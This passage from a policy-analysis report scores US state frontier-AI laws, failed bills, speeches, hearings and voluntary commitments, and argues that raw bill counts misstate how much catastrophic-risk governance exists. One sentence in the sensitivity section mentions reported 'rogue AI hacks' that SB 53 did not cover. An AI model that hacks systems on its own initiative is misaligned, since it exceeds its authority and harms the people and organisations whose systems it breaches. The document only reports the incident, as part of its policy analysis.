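| Zero credit | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| As if enacted | 16.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| Traceable share, with later laws at full weight | 2.4 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| Traceable share, subtracted from later laws | 2.4 | 5.6 | 8.0 |

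In the third row, the total is 10.4, although developers face duties worth only 8.0 points. The fourth row subtracts the extra 2.4 from the laws that inherited the provisions (2.0 from SB 53 and 0.4 from Illinois), so the total is the same as with zero credit. Someone who only needs a total can therefore skip the tracing and give failed bills nothing. Tracing is worth the work for someone who wants to know which political efforts produced the policy, such as a funder who supported the campaign for SB 1047.

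In October 2024, an analyst might have seen a 50 percent chance that California would pass a successor to SB 1047 worth 6.4, and entered 3.2 under SB 1047 as expected policy. Once Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the analyst would have had to move the 3.2 to SB 53 to avoid counting the same future law twice.

A measure of legislative attention should count both SB 1047 and SB 53 in full. This is not double counting, because legislators used committee and floor time on SB 1047 in 2024 and on SB 53 in 2025.

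### Would SB 53 have come anyway?

The 50 percent above is a guess, and the credit for SB 1047 depends heavily on it. There is strong evidence of a connection between SB 1047 and SB 53. The two bills have the same author, and Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The California Assembly lists SB 1047 among SB 53's inspirations, along with the EU AI Act and the report of the working group, which exists because of the veto.

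Some statements from the time suggest that a law was coming, but they don't show that it would have come if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047. Newsom's veto message supported safety rules in principle, and CalChamber (2024) welcomed the veto while expecting work on new standards the following year. Both were reacting to the bill, so they are evidence of what people expected after it failed.

Events before February 2024 are better evidence that something similar would have happened without SB 1047. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the federal government, and EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December. Legislators could have drawn on all of these to write a disclosure law, but it is much less clear that they would have done so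 by 2025.

*Veto Bargaining* (2000), by the political scientist Charles Cameron, presents a theory in which legislators don't know exactly what the president will accept. A veto suggests that the president is harder to satisfy than they had hoped, so they send back a bill with concessions. This gives the president a reason to veto some otherwise acceptable bills in order to get better ones.

Suppose legislators want a law scoring 16 but don't know whether the governor will sign anything up to 16 or only up to 8. If they offer 16 and get a veto, they can pass an 8 a year later, which they value at 7.2 because of the delay. If the chance of a signature is 60 percent, offering 16 first is worth 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 7.2 = 12.5, compared with 8 for offering 8 first. Offering 16 first is better whenever the chance of a signature is above about 9 percent, so a legislature that passes an ambitious bill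 may well be expecting a veto.

SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, as the model predicts for a second offer. But the model gives SB 1047 less credit than it first appears to. If the governor would have signed a bill of strength 8 all along, legislators could have passed one in 2024, and SB 1047 only showed them where the limit was and delayed the law by a year.

The model assumes that legislators already want to act on the subject, so it leaves out the possibility that the first bill created the demand for a law. SB 1047 may have done so, since Newsom wrote that it had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Veto bargaining also usually concerns a president facing a Congress controlled by the other party, whereas California's governor and legislative majorities were all Democratic.

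In New York, the same bargaining took place without a veto, because Hochul's reported threat of one was enough to get the text changed. Counting vetoes would give one for California and none for New York, even though both governors eventually signed versions of the same weaker law.

### Effects of the threat itself

A bill can also change what companies do before legislators vote on it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies restrain themselves to discourage regulation, and tests the model on releases of toxic chemicals in US states. It uses membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and finds that a greater threat led companies to cut their releases. Membership is an indirect measure, since members may also put pressure on companies in other ways.

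It is hard to show a similar effect for SB 1047. Anthropic and OpenAI had safety policies before the bill. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, while the bill was moving through the Senate, but companies also made safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul that month. The bill might have discouraged companies from weakening their policies, but nobody can observe that directly.

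If the threat of SB 1047 did lead a company to adopt safeguards a year early, the analyst can credit the bill with that year without double counting, because no later law includes it. Voluntary action reduces the credit due to SB 53, because a law that requires what companies already do changes little at first. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It argued that competition could otherwise push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure, so much of the law's effect may be in preventing a decline.

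### Did the veto weaken what followed?

This question is about what would have happened if SB 1047 had been signed, whereas the earlier one was about what would have happened if there had been no bill at all. So someone could reasonably think both that SB 1047 led to SB 53 and that the veto did great damage.

On the scores above, the veto led to much weaker policy. SB 53 has two fifths of SB 1047's content score and took effect a year later than SB 1047 would have. Audits will start in Illinois in 2028 instead of in California in 2026. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) called the vetoed bill the country's "most promising opportunity" for responsible safeguards. The veto may also have weakened New York's law, because California's SB 53 was available as a model when Hochul wanted a milder text. If Newsom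 had signed SB 1047, California's law would have been the stricter of the two.

The best argument for the veto is that a stronger law might not have lasted, as Colorado's 2024 act did not. SB 53 passed more easily than SB 1047, with a 37 to 0 vote in the Senate. It later won Anthropic's support, and New York and Illinois then built on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy their models in those states and across the country. But the New York and Illinois laws together add only 1.6 of the 8.0 points, because they mostly repeat California's.

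If the three laws have the 86 percent chance of survival estimated earlier for SB 53, their expected score is 6.9. SB 1047 would have matched that with a 43 percent chance of surviving intact (6.9 ÷ 16), assuming equal compliance and no laws in other states. If SB 1047 is scored at 12 instead of 16, it would have needed a 57 percent chance. By this scoring, the veto helped if lawsuits, federal pressure or the industry would probably have destroyed SB 1047, and it was a loss if the bill would probably have survived.

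No data settles this, because no state has enacted a frontier law as strong as SB 1047. The Illinois audits will provide some evidence. If developers comply without much trouble, the fear that audits would have caused SB 1047 to fail will seem less justified, although the industry had two more years to prepare.

### Failed bills without famous successors

SB 1047 is a poor guide to failed bills in general because people study it for how much followed from it. Virginia's HB 2094 is a useful comparison. It would have required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI for decisions in areas such as jobs, lending and housing to guard against algorithmic discrimination (Levi and Ridgway, 2025, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025, and the House sustained the veto on April 2, according to Plural Policy.

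The Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* called the proposed framework burdensome and pointed to an executive order that already governed the state's own use of AI. In April 2026 a new governor, Abigail Spanberger, signed SB 384 and HB 797, which had passed by votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. The bills direct a state commission to evaluate independent organisations that would verify the safety of AI systems, according to Fathom (2026), an advocacy group that supports the idea.

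California followed its veto with a milder law a year later. Virginia also passed a law a year after its veto, but that law has different aims from the vetoed bill, HB 2094. It is about verifying safety, orders a study and places no duty on any company. Its content score under the rubric is 0, and the share of it traceable to HB 2094 is about 0. A raw count would still show Virginia going from no law to one (or two, if the companion bills count separately).

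Most failed bills never reach a governor. By MultiState's final 2025 figures, 1,064 bills did not become law that year, though some carried over into 2026. If each received the 2.4 points that SB 1047 earned, they would add about 2,550 points, more than 300 times the combined score of the three frontier laws. Even at 0.1 points each, they would add 106, still far more than the three laws combined.

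A better method is to trace a random sample of failed bills by the same rules. The rules could require shared wording or an official document that names the earlier bill. A shared subject would not be enough. SB 1047 passes both tests and HB 2094 passes neither. If 2 of 50 sampled bills had traceable successors, and each deserved a credit of 0.5, the average would be 0.02 per failed bill, or about 21 points across the 1,064 failed bills. Those points would have to be subtracted from the successors' scores, so the overall total would not change.

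A sample that size gives only a rough answer, since 2 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent. The bills also need to be old enough for successors to have appeared. The Illinois audits became law nearly two years after Newsom's veto, and a New York bill on third-party verification (S 10373, listed on FastDemocracy) went to committee in May 2026. Tracing the failed bills of 2025 today would miss any successors that legislators haven't written yet.

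## Weighting speeches, press statements, hearings and declarations

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom promised a new approach, and a year later California enacted SB 53. The promise was not binding, but anyone forecasting California policy at the time should have given it some weight. The same goes for many speeches, press statements, hearings and declarations. How much weight they deserve depends on what the weighted total is meant to measure.

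In a total of binding policy, they all get 0. In a total of attention spent, the best weight is time, such as the minutes a governor spends on AI in an annual address. Expected policy is harder. A statement adds to it only by changing the chance that a binding measure follows:

weight = change in the chance of the measure × the measure's content score × its enforcement discount

Relevance and direction apply as usual. Suppose a governor endorses a bill with a content score of 5 and an enforcement discount of 0.8, raising its chance of passing from 12 to 30 percent. The bill's weight rises from 0.48 to 1.2, so listing the speech separately, with a weight of 0.72, would count the endorsement twice. A statement therefore needs its own entry only until someone introduces a bill.

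### Whether words predict laws

Breunig, Grossman and Schnatterer (*Connecting Government Announcements and Public Policy*, 2019) compared government speeches, such as the US State of the Union address, with nearly 18,000 laws that eight countries passed between 1983 and 2004. They sorted both into seven broad topics, including the economy and welfare. For each country, topic and quarter, they recorded the topic's share of the latest speech and the number of laws passed on that topic, which averaged 3.79.

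Breunig and colleagues' model predicts the logarithm of the number of laws, so a coefficient of b means that a speech entirely about one topic goes with e^b times as many laws on that topic as a speech that ignores it. With speeches as the only predictor, the coefficient was 6.99, which implies about a thousand times as many laws and is not believable. Some topics always get both more speech time and more laws, and some countries pass more laws on everything. The coefficient fell to 0.31 once the model allowed for these differences, and to 0.30 with further controls, such as the state of the economy and whether an election was near.

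A coefficient of 0.30 means 35 percent more laws. In their example of economic laws in Germany, the model predicts seven laws in a quarter if the speech ignores the economy and just over nine if it covers nothing else. (They also give a range of eight to nearly thirteen, which doesn't fit the coefficient.)

A topic's share of real speeches changes much less than that. If the share rises by 10 percentage points, the coefficient implies 3 percent more laws, or about 0.11 extra laws per quarter on an average topic. The coefficient's standard error is 0.16, so its 95 percent range runs from just below 0 to about 0.61. Breunig and colleagues conclude that raising a topic in a speech has a substantive effect on lawmaking, but their estimates are also consistent with almost no effect.

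Election pledges look much more reliable. *The fulfillment of parties election pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) covers 18,743 pledges from 12 countries. Parties that went on to govern kept 59 percent of their 8,547 pledges at least partly, and British governing parties kept 86 percent. The 2017 journal version, *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, covers more than 20,000 pledges.

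The high rate partly reflects the definition of a pledge. A statement counted only if a researcher could later check whether the promised thing had happened, so "we support fair treatment for all" did not count. Most political talk about AI would fail that test. The total also includes 755 promises to leave something unchanged, and governments kept 89 percent of those, compared with 56 percent of promises to change something.

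Some pledges would also have come true whoever made them. In Germany, 45 percent of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled. An analyst should therefore credit a statement only for how much it changes the forecast.

Members of Congress often use press releases and newsletters to claim credit for past work. *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by the political scientist Justin Grimmer and colleagues, who combined senators' press releases with a 2006 voter survey. They found marginally significant evidence that senators who more often claimed credit for spending in their states had higher approval. According to Simas and colleagues, how often a member claims credit shapes voters' impressions more than the total amount of money claimed. A member with ten small grants to announce therefore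 has a reason to issue ten press releases, which would inflate a raw count.

Simas and colleagues also tested whether credit claims reflect real work. They used software to classify tweets, Facebook posts and newsletters by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022, and compared each member's number of credit claims with their Legislative Effectiveness Score. A 1 percent higher score was associated with 0.12 to 0.24 percent more claims, depending on the platform and the controls. At that rate, a member with twice the score makes only 9 to 18 percent more claims. Claim counts therefore contain some information about effectiveness, but they would make a highly productive legislator look much like an unproductive one.

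### Estimating a weight from data

An analyst with enough statements and laws can estimate a weight directly:

1. Code each statement by topic, state and quarter.
2. Code each law in the same way, using the quarter in which the governor signed it.
3. Regress the number of laws on earlier statements:

   log(expected laws) = topic effect + state effect + quarter effect + β × statements in the previous four quarters + γ × laws in the previous four quarters + δ × news coverage

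4. Convert β into laws. One more statement goes with (e^β − 1) × the average number of laws, in each of the next four quarters.
5. Multiply the result by the average content score and enforcement discount of laws on that topic.

MultiState's 67 deepfake laws for 2025 work out at about 0.34 per state per quarter. If β were 0.02, one more statement would go with 0.34 × 0.02 × 4, or about 0.027 extra laws. With a content score of 2.8 and a discount of 0.7, the statement's weight would be about 0.05. It would take about 37 such statements to equal one deepfake law. (The value of β is made up.)

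**A crisis can cause both the statements and the laws.** Suppose a state normally has 2 speeches and 0.4 laws on AI per quarter, but has 10 speeches and 2 laws in the quarters after an accident. Comparing these quarters gives 0.2 extra laws per extra speech, even if no speech influenced any legislator. The quarter effects remove shocks that hit every state equally, and the news control removes some of the rest. This matters less for a simple forecast, since the speeches still help predict laws. But it would matter if politicians gave more speeches to raise their state's score.

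Three states have passed frontier laws in two years, so 397 of the 400 combinations of state and quarter had no new frontier law. Three laws may be too few to estimate β for frontier laws alone with a regression. It is better to estimate β for all AI laws together and use that estimate for frontier laws, with a wide uncertainty range.

Laws may come before the statements that seem to cause them, because officials often announce what they have already decided. Breunig and colleagues matched each speech with laws from the same quarter, so a law passed two weeks before a speech could count as a result of it. To check for this, the analyst can add statements from the following four quarters to the regression. If later speeches predict earlier laws just as well, officials are mostly using speeches to announce decisions already made.

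### What makes a statement worth more

Data on AI statements are thin, so most weights will come from judgment. A few features justify a higher one:

- **The speaker can act alone.** A president who announces an executive order doesn't need anyone's vote. The pledge data support this. Parties in majority coalitions had about a third of the odds of keeping a pledge that single-party majority governments had. Single-party governments without a majority did about as well as those with one, so having to share the executive seems to be the bigger obstacle.
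- **The statement names an instrument and a date.** Anyone can check whether a governor signed an order by June 30. Nobody can check whether a governor takes AI safety seriously.
- **Reversing it would be costly.** The speaker may already have spent money, signed an agreement or won allies who would complain in public.

A simple scale starts with a 2 percent chance that the measure follows within a year, and multiplies the odds by 3 for each feature:

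| Features present | Odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| Two | 9 to 49 | 16% |
| All three | 27 to 49 | 36% |

The factor of 3 roughly matches the coalition result for the first feature. It is a guess for the other two, and the 2 percent is also a guess. The analyst should subtract the chance that the measure would have followed without the statement, which is often close to zero for a new idea.

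### Proving models safe before release

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that reportedly could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying "possibly an executive order" under which companies would release some future models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The FDA approves medicines in the United States.

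Under the rubric for laws, such a requirement might earn 4 points for the ban on unapproved releases, 2 for a duty to test, 3 for expert checking and 2 for penalties. With a coverage of 0.8, its content score would be 8.8, well above SB 53's 6.4. But Hassett could not sign an order, gave no date and had left room to drop the idea. The remark named an instrument but no date, which is only half a feature. Counting that generously as one full feature gives a 6 percent chance and a weight of about 0.5. Treating the remark as settled policy would have overstated its weight more than 15-fold.

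The technology industry and others in the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A draft order then replaced it with voluntary testing.

President Trump's position was harder to forecast. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of May 21. The invitation had every feature on the list, because the president could act alone, the instrument and date were definite, and cancelling would be embarrassing. Trump postponed the signing that same day, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken with him in the hours before.

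Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). But Görgen reports that the draft gave the government 90 days of access to the most capable models before launch, while the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. An analyst who coded the postponement as a permanent reversal would have been wrong within two weeks, and one who scored the draft would have scored the order too high.

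The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers can ask whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model", and can let the government test it. The order says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order places no duty on developers, so it scores 0 for content under the rubric.

The agencies' 60-day deadline was August 1, and the White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework. But it did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The text was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so nobody outside the government and the companies involved could score it.

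Voluntary testing may still reduce risk, so it deserves its own column, separate from binding policy. Much of this testing came before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CSIS notes. Görgen dates the new agreements to May 5, the day before Hassett spoke. If outside testing is worth 3 points and the order raises the share of the risk it covers from 80 to 90 percent, the order adds 0.3. (Both percentages are illustrative.)

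On June 12, according to CSIS, the government also issued a binding export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Hassett had talked about safety tests, so an analyst tracking that proposal could easily have missed the directive.

The regression would also handle these events poorly. Hassett's remark and the June order fall in the same quarter, so a model that uses only statements from earlier quarters would not link them. A model that included statements from the same quarter would link the remark to the order, but Mythos had prompted both.

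### The Seoul commitments

Twenty AI companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a May 2024 summit in Seoul. They promised to assess severe risks, decide how to reduce them, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company could keep the promise on its own, and it specified a document and a deadline, but the main consequence of breaking it was embarrassment.

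METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies in March 2025, all of them signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies before the summit. Of the 17 other signatories, nine, or 53 percent, had published one by March 2025. This is far above the 16 percent that the scale gives a statement with two features, because publishing a document is much easier than passing a law. The scale is meant for binding measures, and its estimates will be too low for measures that are easy to carry out.

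The commitments score 0 in the total for binding policy. In the voluntary column, a framework that a company writes and follows is worth 2 points. If those nine companies accounted for a fifth of the catastrophic risk, and half of them would have published a policy anyway, the commitments would add 2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.2 points. SB 53 now makes such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, so the analyst should remove those developers' voluntary points.

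The Seoul commitments may also have influenced the laws. CSIS finds that the commitments and the state frontier bills share four elements: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. But SB 1047 and Anthropic's policy both came before the commitments, and CSIS describes governments and companies as influencing each other. This evidence doesn't show how much the commitments influenced the later laws.

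### Hearings

A hearing can be weighted for attention by multiplying its length by the number of members present. A three-hour hearing on AI with 12 members present gets a weight of 36 member-hours, about 11 times the 3.3 member-hours for a ten-minute slot on one AI bill with 20 members present.

In a measure of expected policy, a hearing's weight depends on whether it is about a bill. If it is, the weight for the bill's stage already includes the hearing. Where committees choose which bills to hear, a hearing raises the bill's chance of passing, so the analyst should adjust that chance and not count the hearing separately. In Colorado, every bill gets a hearing, so no adjustment is needed.

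A hearing without a bill is more like a speech. A committee chair can't pass a law alone, so a general hearing on catastrophic risk starts with a 2 percent chance of leading to one. If that law would resemble SB 53, which has a content score of 6.4, the hearing is worth about 0.13 before any enforcement discount. Repeated hearings on one subject don't each add a separate chance of a law, so fifty of them are worth less than one SB 53, even though their individual weights add up to about 6.4. If the chair announces a bill and a filing date, the weight should rise to that of a statement with one feature.

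The analyst can easily improve on the 2 percent by tracing a random sample of hearings from several years ago, using the method for failed bills. Promises that company executives make as witnesses need separate entries, because an executive can often act without waiting for a legislature.

### Counting mentions

Counting how often legislators mention AI takes less work than reading what they say. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, found that mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled from the 2017 to 2019 Congress to the next one, which it called the most AI-focused in history. The figure predates ChatGPT, so it is useful only as a record of early interest.

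A researcher builds such a series by searching a set of documents for chosen terms and adding up the hits. The total depends on the terms, because a search for "artificial intelligence" can miss a debate about deepfakes. It also depends on whether the researcher counts every use of a term or each speech or document that contains one.

One event can produce many mentions of AI. For a bill, they may appear in the original text, each amended version, the committee report and the floor debate. Suppose one Congress has 40 AI events with 4 mentions each, and the next has 50 events with 10 mentions each. Mentions more than triple, from 160 to 500, while events increase by only a quarter.

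Counts of press coverage also count the same event more than once. For example, the radio station 560 The Answer carries an Associated Press report on the June order on its website, as *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026). Every outlet that reprints the report adds another hit for the same signing.

A table with one row per event, listing the documents that mention it, avoids counting the same event more than once. Researchers who can't read every document can count each one that mentions AI once and divide by the total number of documents, so that a longer record doesn't look like greater interest. Either count can be used to track attention over time if the search terms and sources stay the same. Neither should be included in a total of expected policy effects, because a speech that dismisses the risks of AI would count as much as one that proposes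 a law against them.

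## A worked total for catastrophic risk: do raw counts overstate it?

This section combines all the steps in one calculation. It estimates how much the AI laws from the 2025 state sessions will do about catastrophic risk from 2026 through 2028, using what an analyst could know in December 2026.

A reader can draw three conclusions from a raw count, and weighting changes each of them differently:

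- **Level:** how much governance of catastrophic risk exists.
- **Share:** how much of all AI governance concerns catastrophic risk.
- **Trend:** how fast governance of catastrophic risk is growing.

### Shares before weighting

| 2025 state sessions | All AI | Frontier models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 1,136 | about 40 | 3.5% |
| Laws enacted | 137 | 2 | 1.5% |
| Laws with mandates on private companies | 27 | 2 | 7.4% |

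The totals are MultiState's figures from November 2025, plus the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December. The figure of 40 is Adler's rough upper estimate of how many bills matter to frontier developers, and some of those may have little to do with catastrophes.

Two laws out of 40 bills is a success rate of 5 percent, against 12 percent for AI bills in general. That doesn't prove frontier bills do worse, because if only 15 of the 40 were really about catastrophic risk, the rate would be 13 percent.

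The share of laws also depends on the tracker. SB 53 and RAISE make up about 2 percent of the roughly 100 laws that Jamison and Palacios Figueroa report, 1.3 percent of Brennen's 159, and 0.9 percent of the total when they are added to the 219 in the Vanderbilt database.

### The level

Both laws get a relevance of 1, a direction of +1 and a stage weight of 1. SB 53 has a content score of 6.4, and RAISE gets 0.8 for what it adds to SB 53. The survival and compliance figures for SB 53 are the ones from the enforcement estimate. RAISE applies for 24 of the 36 months, and its compliance figure is 0.5 because New York has a named enforcer but no enforcement record yet.

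| Item | Content added | Time in force | Survival | Compliance | Expected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 6.4 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.6 | 3.30 |
| New York RAISE Act | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| About 38 other frontier bills | 0 | | | | 0 |
| **Total** | **7.2** | | | | **3.53** |

The other bills get 0 because they have died or have almost no time left to pass. Any that became law in 2026 belong in that year's total. Montana's rule on AI in critical infrastructure is partly relevant, but Montana has about 0.3 percent of the US population, so the rule's score rounds to 0.

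SB 53 would score 6.4 if it lasted and every company complied. The 2025 laws are worth a little over half that. A funder who treated 40 bills as 40 such laws would overestimate the level by a factor of about 70. Few people would go that far, but citing a long list of bills as proof that the field is crowded is a milder version of the same mistake.

### The share

Calculating the share requires scores for the other 135 laws. The deepfake score of 2.8 comes from the rubric, and the scores for the other groups are illustrative averages.

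Adding these scores directly would overstate the total, because the deepfake law's coverage of 0.4 referred to harm within one state. If all 65 deepfake laws kept that figure in a national total, they would together cover 26 times the country's deepfake harm. Each score therefore also needs to be multiplied by its reach, the share of the national problem that falls within the state.

An average state has 2 percent of the US population, but the private mandates get 6 percent because 11 of the 25 come from California and Texas, which together have about a fifth of the population. The frontier laws need no such reduction because they bind the few companies whose models people use across the country, and their coverage of 0.8 already refers to the national risk.

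| Group | Laws | Content score | Discount | Reach | Expected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 65 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 2.18 |
| Public bodies only | 19 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Other private mandates | 25 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 2.70 |
| No mandates | 26 | 0 | | | 0 |
| Frontier models | 2 | as above | as above | 1 | 3.53 |
| **Total** | **137** | | | | **8.75** |

The two frontier laws make up 1.5 percent of the laws but 40 percent of the weighted total. The raw count therefore greatly overstates the level of lawmaking on catastrophic risk and understates its share. Most AI laws are narrow or cover one state's residents, while the frontier laws bind the companies where most of the risk lies.

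State rankings change for the same reason. In 2025 California ranked 12th and Illinois 34th by number of AI bills signed into law, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). California ranked first when laws are weighted by their effect on catastrophic risk policy.

The 40 percent is a share of regulatory strength, not of harm prevented. Adding points for deepfakes to points for catastrophes treats the two problems as equally large. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is a hundred times more important could accept the 40 percent figure and still think the risk is badly neglected.

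### How much the weights matter

Each weight could reasonably be different. For example, SB 53's whistleblower protection may deserve less than a full point, which would lower the law's content score. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

There are two reasons to doubt the coverage of 0.8. First, CSIS notes that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) had passed the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, and that about 15 were between a tenth of the threshold and the threshold. Companies rarely publish these figures, so the list probably misses some. Second, SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack that California later sued over. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue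 AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called that a mistake.

The table changes one assumption at a time, then all of them together.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range | Total for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's points under the rubric | 8 | 6 to 10 | 2.7 to 4.4 |
| Coverage of both laws | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 1.8 to 4.0 |
| Survival of both laws | 0.86 | 0.59 to 0.95 | 2.4 to 3.9 |
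| Compliance with SB 53 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.9 to 5.2 |
| Points that RAISE adds | 1 | 0 to 8 | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| All five at once | | | 0.4 to 10.0 |

Raw counts overstate the level under every combination. Even a total of 10.0 is worth only about one and a half fully effective SB 53s, so counting the 40 bills as 40 such laws would overestimate the level by a factor of about 25. At the low end of the totals, the factor is about 600. The size of the overestimate is very uncertain, but its existence isn't, because only two of the 40 bills became law.

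The conclusion about the share is weaker. Companies often apply one state's rules everywhere, so the private mandates might reach 30 percent of the country instead of 6. That alone would cut the frontier share from 40 to 18 percent. If every frontier assumption also takes its lowest value, the share falls to 2.6 percent, which is above the frontier share of laws (1.5 percent) but below its share of bills introduced (3.5 percent). In that case, raising the average score of the private mandates from 3 to 5.5 would lower the share to 1.5 percent.

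Without the adjustment for reach, the frontier share is 2.0 percent at the baseline, and 1.0 percent if the frontier laws' coverage is 0.4. The claim that weighting raises the share therefore depends on counting state laws by how much of the country they affect. That adjustment is well justified, but anyone quoting the 40 percent should mention it.

The total also depends heavily on SB 53, which supplies 94 percent of it. If courts struck down SB 53, however, the total would fall by only about half, because RAISE would no longer duplicate that law and would count in full, at 6.4 × 0.67 × 0.86 × 0.5, or 1.8. Removing RAISE instead would lower the total by 6 percent. An index of this kind is in effect an assessment of two laws, and readers will learn more from the notes on those laws than from the total.

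### 2026 and the trend

Few of the more than 1,500 AI bills in the 2026 sessions were about frontier models. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* names eight such bills in six states, which would be about 0.5 percent of the total, though the list may not be complete.

Two measures on frontier models became law. Illinois's SB 315 adds 0.8 for its audits, which start in 2028. Many of the law's other main duties also begin that year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Multiplying the 0.8 by one-third, because the audits are in force for one year out of three, then by 0.86 for survival and 0.5 for compliance, gives about 0.1 of expected policy through 2028.

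Connecticut's SB 5 is a broad package that Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 27 as Public Act 26-15, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). Its 39 sections cover subjects such as companion chatbots, hiring software and layoff notices. Its frontier provisions use the same thresholds as California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). But they only protect whistleblowers. The law doesn't require safety frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

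Developers may not punish employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. By January 1, 2027, large developers must also have a way for employees to report such dangers anonymously, and must tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

Under the rubric, whistleblower protection and the fine earn 1 point each. Multiplied by a coverage of 0.8, SB 5 scores 1.6 by itself, but it adds nothing to a total that already includes California's whistleblower rules.

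One clause could change that. *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), by the Connecticut legislature's research office, covers an April version of the bill that required a large developer to act immediately to eliminate a danger if it investigated a report and confirmed the danger. This duty to act is worth 2 points, or 1.6 after adjusting for coverage, which is twice what the Illinois audits add. FPF's summary of the signed law doesn't mention the duty, so a scorer has to read the final act to see whether it survived.

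Even if it did, the developer would decide for itself whether the danger was real. The April version also capped the fine at $1,000 per violation, which is 0.0002 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million. The rubric gives such a fine the same point as California's $1 million, so the scorer should lower compliance to account for the difference.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
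| AI bills | 635 | 1,136 | more than 1,500 |
| Laws with frontier duties | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Content score added | 0 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Content score in force on December 31 | 0 | 0 | 6.4 |

(The last two rows assume that Connecticut adds nothing.)

From 2025 to 2026 the number of bills rose by about a third and the number of frontier laws stayed the same, but the new laws added 89 percent less to the content score. So raw counts overstate the trend in 2026, though they understated it in 2025, when bills rose by 79 percent and frontier legislation went from nothing to almost all of its present strength. There was no binding policy until 2026, and the amount will keep rising until 2028 even if legislators pass nothing more.

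Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows five states and, in June, listed three enacted measures under restrictions on developers and deployers. They were RAISE, the amendment that weakened RAISE, and Virginia's study of independent verification. A raw count treats these as three restrictions, while a weighted total counts RAISE once, as amended, and scores the study 0.

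### Governance that bill counts miss

State bills are only part of what governs frontier developers, so a total for state law understates governance of the risk as a whole.

The largest omission is the EU AI Act. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and regulators can also apply them to smaller models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, as CSIS explains.

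Under the rubric, those duties might earn 7 points, with 2 more for the European AI Office's oversight and 2 for fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. Multiplying the total of 11 by a coverage of 0.8 gives a score of 8.8, higher than the 8.0 for all three state frontier laws. The two scores shouldn't be added in full, because many of the duties are the same.

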